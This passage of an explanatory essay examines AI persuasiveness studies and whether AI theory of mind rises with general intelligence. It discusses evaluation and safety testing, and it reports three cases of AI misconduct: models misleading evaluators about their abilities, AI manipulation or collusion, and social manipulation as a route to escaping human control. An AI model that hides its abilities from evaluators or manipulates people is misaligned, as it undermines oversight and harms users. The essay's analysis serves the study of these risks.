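| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21. The effects on opinion had mostly faded at follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

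The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of under two points. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The groups also differed in other ways, so this figure doesn't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasiveness, but it fits well with the effect of the limit.

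A persuader who makes many claims doesn't need to know which one will work. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of mattering to a particular listener, and the persuader picks claims without knowing anything about the listener. The chance of making at least one claim that matters is 46% with 12 claims (1 − 0.95¹²) and 85% with 37, even though the persuader understands the listener no better. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation. Other possibilities are that every claim adds a little, or that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

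The models' instructions also make it hard to credit their success to understanding individuals. In the policy experiments, the researchers told the models to focus on giving information, because earlier research had found this to be the most effective strategy. In the donation experiment, they told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. A model could follow either instruction in much the same way with everyone.

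In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Perhaps tailoring the approach to the individual matters little when strangers discuss policy for 15 minutes, or perhaps these persuaders weren't very good at it.

None of this shows that the models understood their listeners poorly. The AI still matched trained debaters when its length and speed were limited, perhaps partly by choosing the right claims for each person. To test this, researchers would have to hold the amount of information constant and vary only who it was meant for. For example, a model could talk to Priya and Daniel, who both oppose the same policy, and then write each a closing message of ten claims. Half of such pairs would receive their own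 messages, and the other half would receive each other's. If people changed their minds more after reading the message written for them, the model must have learned something useful about them from the conversation.

Researchers could also ask the model to predict, before Priya reads anything, which of two messages will persuade her more. They would show each message to a random half of the listeners and check whether it worked better on those the model had picked it for than on the others. Without this comparison, a model could score well by picking whichever message is more persuasive in general.

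## What follows for expectations about AI

Experiments can only test AI systems that already exist, so writers on AI have to rely on argument to predict how well a much more capable system would understand people. Some argue that a system that is better at predicting everything else will also predict people better. Others point out that intelligence and theory of mind don't always go together in humans, so an AI could excel at science and still misread people. Still others define intelligence to include social skill.

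### People as one more thing to predict

The case for expecting both abilities to improve together has three premises:

1. Working out what someone thinks or will do is a prediction problem like any other.
2. A better general predictor gets more out of the same evidence, whatever the problem.
3. The evidence about people contains more than current predictors get out of it.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a strong version of the second premise. It argues that nobody can build "a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer", because general intelligence is the ability to learn how any kind of thing behaves, from particles to markets to the plots of novels, and to plan with that knowledge. On this view, an AI that could invent a new field of mathematics would have this ability, so it could also learn to deceive people.

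In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the original poster suggests that a general intelligence could work out how to deal with people in much the same way as a person could work out how to play tic-tac-toe. Someone who forgot everything about the game, reread the rules and thought for an hour would probably realise that the centre square is a good first move, and would easily beat an opponent who moves at random.

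But no list of rules specifies how people behave. A player can work out from the rules of the guessing game that the equilibrium is zero, but someone has to watch students play to learn that they reason only one or two steps ahead. Predicting people therefore requires data about them and feedback when the predictions are wrong.

Language models have plenty of data about other minds, because people have written an enormous amount about what they thought, wanted and did. Keeping track of what a detective doesn't yet know, for instance, helps a model predict the next line of a detective story. Feedback on social judgments is scarcer than feedback on mathematics, where a program can check millions of answers. If a model advises someone not to mention a colleague's late report, it will rarely get feedback on how the colleague reacted.

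People can also predict others' reactions from their own, which a machine may be unable to do. You can guess whether a friend will laugh at a joke by noticing whether you find it funny. An AI that doesn't react to jokes as people do would have to learn from examples what people find funny. This may not be much of a disadvantage, since relying on your own reactions also causes egocentric errors, and a model trained on the writing of millions of people doesn't have to start from one person's perspective. Such models can still be wrong, and some have predicted that people would choose between gambles more rationally than people actually do.

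The third premise depends on headroom, Grace's (2022) term in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* for the room for improvement above human performance. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) Some tasks, like tic-tac-toe, have little headroom because people already do them almost perfectly. Others, like forecasting the weather far ahead, have little because they quickly become impossible for anyone. Weather is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days to the forecast (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

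Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but she also describes a possible future in which advanced AI can't predict or manipulate people much better than people already can. Strangers, at least, seem to have room to improve at inferring passing thoughts, since close friends did much better in Ickes's studies. However, friends have years of extra evidence, so their scores don't show how much more a smarter stranger could learn from the same video.

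A limit on forecasting may also matter less for influencing people than for predicting them, because a persuader can see how someone reacts and adjust without having predicted the reaction.

The argument makes it likely that more capable AI will predict people better on average. It doesn't show how much better, or that an AI's understanding of people will improve as fast as its scientific ability.

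### Brilliant at science, bad with people

The opposite argument starts from the human evidence:

1. In humans, theory of mind and intelligence are partly separate.
2. They are separate because understanding people requires some processes that scientific reasoning does not.
3. Developers could improve an AI's scientific reasoning without improving its counterparts of those processes.

The first premise has reasonable support, since test scores correlate only weakly and some patients with frontal injuries have social deficits that their fluid intelligence doesn't explain. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) gives some support to the third, noting that AI systems are becoming smarter through training on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding. Programs that predict protein shapes already do useful science without representing anyone's beliefs, but they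 can't invent a new field of science, so they don't refute the claim about genius engineers.

The argument is weaker for language models. Brain injuries show how the human brain divides up its work, but a neural network may divide the work differently. So much of what people write is about people that a model trained on most of the physics literature has usually been trained on many novels and arguments too. Language models therefore also learn about people before anyone trains them to solve scientific problems.

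An AI could correctly identify what a person knows and still wrongly predict what they will do. Many of the models that correctly identified that Mary was unaware of the mould in her crisps still predicted that she would report it.

### Working people out by effort

Commenters on the LessWrong essay debated a possible human example of a genius engineer who is not a schemer. One pointed out that mathematicians score higher than other people on tests of autistic traits and are more often diagnosed as autistic, and that classic autism tests involve inferring false beliefs. This suggests that great technical ability can coexist with poor theory of mind.

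This is weak evidence. A higher average score for autistic traits doesn't show that mathematicians fail false-belief tests, and many autistic adults pass them.

A second commenter, who scored high for autistic traits and had qualified three times for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, replied that such mathematicians may dislike deception and have little practice at it, but can still reason about it. They can solve puzzles about liars and notice when a suspect's story contradicts the evidence. If they had to keep up a pretence, they could carefully work out everything it implied. The first commenter answered that a quick search had mostly turned up evidence that autistic people have more difficulty with deception.

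The original poster tried to explain both observations. In most people, the brain may reinforce thoughts that led to a good social result, such as making someone smile, and so build social instincts. If this reinforcement is weaker in autistic people, they will develop fewer of these instincts, but can compensate by working out rules for social situations and memorising them. The poster expects a superintelligent AI to be much better at this, and also able to rewrite its own instincts, which people can't do.

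The poster called this account a "half-educated guess", and research on compensation in autism has given mixed results. But the point about AI doesn't depend on this explanation of autism. Humans are slow at working people out by deliberate effort, and by the time someone understands why a remark gave offence, the conversation has moved on. An AI can reason at length between two messages, and extended reasoning greatly improved models' answers to questions about deeply nested beliefs.

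However, effort can't replace missing facts. Helen could think about Tom all night without discovering that he saw the deadline as a rough guide. Effort also helps only if something prompts the reasoner to make it, and the models that misjudged Mary often needed a reminder of what she didn't know.

### Would a wider range strengthen the link?

Another objection to the argument from human evidence is that people differ too little in intelligence. If AI systems differ far more, intelligence could be strongly linked to theory of mind among them even if the link is weak among people.

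The size of this effect follows from how a correlation works. Among people, a difference of one standard deviation in intelligence goes with a difference of *r* standard deviations in theory-of-mind scores, where *r* is the correlation. This is the slope. Everything else that affects the scores produces scatter around the slope, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). Now suppose that a group is *k* times as spread out in intelligence, while the slope and scatter stay the same. Intelligence then contributes *k*²*r*² to the variance of the scores, and the scatter still contributes 1 − *r*². The new correlation is:

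R = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

For *r* = 0.24 and *k* = 5, this gives 1.2/√(0.942 + 1.44), or about 0.78.

| Spread in intelligence compared with people | Correlation | How often the more intelligent of two scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.24 | 58% |
| 2 times | 0.44 | 65% |
| 3 times | 0.60 | 70% |
| 5 times | 0.78 | 78% |
| 10 times | 0.93 | 88% |

So a weak correlation among people is compatible with a strong one over a wider range of intelligence. But the slope is the same in both cases, so the stronger correlation doesn't imply a large advantage. An AI five standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, the equivalent of an IQ of 175, would be only 1.2 standard deviations above average in theory of mind (5 × 0.24), and about one person in nine would still do better. With the higher correlation of 0.41, the rough estimate that allows for unreliable tests and narrow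 samples, about one person in fifty would do better.

The calculation also assumes that the slope continues far beyond the human range. The two sides disagree about this, and data on people can't settle it. Crops grow better with more fertiliser over the range that farmers normally use, but five times as much can kill them. The slope for theory of mind might flatten out if, as Apperly and colleagues suggest, most adults already have enough working memory for most social tasks. It might reverse if very intelligent minds project their own reasoning onto others. It might also get steeper if some insights about people require more intelligence than any human has.

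Grace doubts that people are so alike. In chess, the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be from 400 to 2,800 points. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach world-champion level until 1997. The human range therefore seems wide compared with the range below it. But the objection is about the range above people, and chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player.

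### Strange intelligence

The calculation treats intelligence as a single quantity that an AI could have more of. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this assumption. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they see no correct way to weight them all to produce one score.

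Suppose system A scores 95 in science and 60 in understanding people, while system B scores 75 in both. A is ahead by 77.5 to 75 if the two subjects count equally, but B is ahead by 75 to about 72 if understanding people counts double. Neither weighting is the correct one, so which system is ahead depends on the weights chosen.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than people at some things and worse at others, with occasional errors that hardly any human would make. For example, an image classifier might recognise thousands of objects but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack intelligence.

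Part of their case is weak. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people's intellectual skills are poorly correlated, although researchers have found positive correlations among mental tests for more than a century. Some studies have also found strong correlations among language models' scores. But a model can be uneven compared with people even if its abilities improve together, as in this invented example:

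| | Mathematics | Understanding people |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 | 30 |
| Second model | 70 | 40 |
| Third model | 90 | 50 |
| Average person | 60 | 60 |

The two scores correlate perfectly across the three models, yet the third model is far better than the average person at mathematics and worse at understanding people. A high correlation among models therefore doesn't show that they will overtake people in both abilities at the same time.

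Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't show that it has broad abilities. This is compatible with Ullman's view that a model's failures on slightly altered stories should count for more than its high average score. A model that predicts Sam will believe the label on a transparent bag may still understand people well in most situations, but someone who wants to rely on it needs to know when it makes such mistakes.

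### When "intelligence" already includes charisma

Some writers on AI risk avoid the question of whether theory of mind is separate from general intelligence by defining intelligence broadly. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers the complaint that clever people often lack charisma. It argues that charisma also comes from the brain, and it uses "artificial intelligence" to cover everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears.

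The argument has two premises:

1. Intelligence includes all the mental abilities that separate people from mice, and social skill is one of them.
2. A superintelligent AI would far exceed people in intelligence.

The conclusion that a superintelligent AI would far exceed people in social skill follows only if the second premise means that the AI exceeds people in every one of these abilities. In that case, anyone who calls an AI superintelligent has already assumed that it has great social skill. Similarly, if an "all-round athlete" is someone who runs and swims better than everyone else, then all-round athletes swim well by definition, but we can't infer from this whether the fastest runner in the world can swim.

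An AI that surpassed every scientist but misread people would not count as superintelligent, but it could still exist and be useful or dangerous. A stroke can damage speech without damaging the ability to recognise faces, or the reverse, even though both abilities come from the brain. So the fact that charisma and engineering skill both come from the brain doesn't show that an AI with one would have the other.

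A defender could reply that the definition describes the system AI companies are trying to build, and that the warnings are about that system. This is fair, but it leaves open whether the companies will succeed and which abilities will come first.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every area of interest. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he accepts that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, but an AI that was very good at AI research could use that skill to build its own social skills. Social manipulation is one of six "superpowers" he thinks would help an AI take control, because the AI could use it to escape human control or gain support.

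This is a claim about cause and effect, not a definition, and its weak point is again feedback. An AI can test a new way of proving theorems by itself, but it needs people to test a new way of persuading them. An AI that talks to millions of users could get this feedback quickly if it could learn from their reactions. One confined to a laboratory would have to rely on old text and simulated people.

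### Does understanding people bring power?

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals creates a different problem. Patel points out that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person ever. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition is similar but requires that the goals be achieved by using information.) Physicists are very good at abstract reasoning, but they don't run the world. In Patel's view, powerful people owe their position mostly to having the authority and trust to get many others to work with them.

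Grace also thinks that writers on AI risk exaggerate how much power intelligence brings. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people have discovered and built. She estimates that within a modern society, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might have none of them.

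A commenter on Patel's post replied that people have to combine their different talents, whereas one AI could have both a great physicist's understanding and a successful politician's feel for people. Thousands of copies of that AI could then work together. The commenter assumes that the same system will have both abilities, which is the point in dispute. If it does, its makers can't count on it being clever but socially helpless.

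Understanding people doesn't guarantee influence either. A stranger who knows exactly what you are thinking still has to get you to open the door. But social skill can win trust and allies, so it may make up for a lack of other advantages better than scientific skill can. Grace imagines one future in which AI systems own nothing, can't vote and are widely distrusted, yet speak so persuasively that people might hand them power anyway.

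### Testing social ability separately

If general benchmarks predict social ability well, developers can use them to judge when a model might become dangerously manipulative. If they don't, a model could become dangerously manipulative without its benchmark scores showing it.

| Expectation | General benchmark scores | Separate tests of social ability |
|---|---|---|
| A better predictor predicts people better | Good guide to social ability | Mostly confirm what the general scores suggest |
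| The abilities come apart | Poor guide | Essential, with possible surprises in both directions |
| AI is a strange intelligence | Poor guide | Essential, and they must cover many kinds of situation |

The argument from definition has no place in the table, because it makes no prediction about which scores will go together.

Separate tests of social ability would be worthwhile even if general capability predicted it very well across all models. With a correlation of 0.97, knowing a model's general score reduces the typical error in guessing its social score by 76% (1 − √(1 − 0.97²)). But if the leading models differ only a tenth as much in general capability as all models do, the correlation among them drops to 0.37, and the reduction in error is only 7%.

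Nguyen recommends testing models in more realistic settings, such as personal assistants, groups of AI agents and simulated social networks. Most existing benchmarks consist only of questions, and several experiments found a gap between how models answer questions and how they act, which supports this recommendation.

Nguyen also warns that a model might lie about its theory of mind during an evaluation, and cites studies in which models misled evaluators about other abilities. A low score could therefore be hard to interpret. A model that understood people well would be better at working out what its evaluators hoped to find, so the tests might be least reliable for such models, which are also the ones that most need testing.

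### The same skill for helping and deceiving

Suppose Rosa asks an AI assistant about holidays, and it infers from her messages that she is worried about money. It could use the same inference to suggest a cheaper trip or to sell her an expensive loan.

Nguyen suggests that better theory of mind in AI could improve simulations of human behaviour for social science, but could also make fraud and misinformation more personalised and help AI agents exploit one another or collude in secret. Models can already infer an author's age, education and social status from text, even after someone has tried to anonymise it.

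If social ability rises with general capability, more capable models will bring both greater benefits and greater dangers, and each will need stronger safeguards against manipulation. If the two can develop separately, developers might be able to build a system that is excellent at research but poor at manipulating people, though it could also misunderstand requests or fail to foresee how people will use its discoveries. If AI is a strange intelligence, the main danger may be misplaced trust. An assistant that has understood Rosa well for months could suddenly misjudge her in a way no friend would, after she has stopped checking its advice.

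Writers also disagree about whether developers can remove the dangerous parts of theory of mind. Nguyen suggests making a model unlearn some abilities, or changing its internal activity, to reduce the risks while keeping the useful kinds of theory of mind. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* predicts that this will fail in a general intelligence, because it could work out the missing skill again. In Yuheng Wu's experiment on small sets of parameters, damage to theory of mind also made models worse at understanding language, which suggests that it would be difficult to remove theory of mind without harming other abilities.

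A more direct test would be to train a model until it could no longer manipulate people in realistic conversations, then check whether it was still as good at science. Researchers would also have to check whether the ability to manipulate came back when the model had plenty of time to reason.
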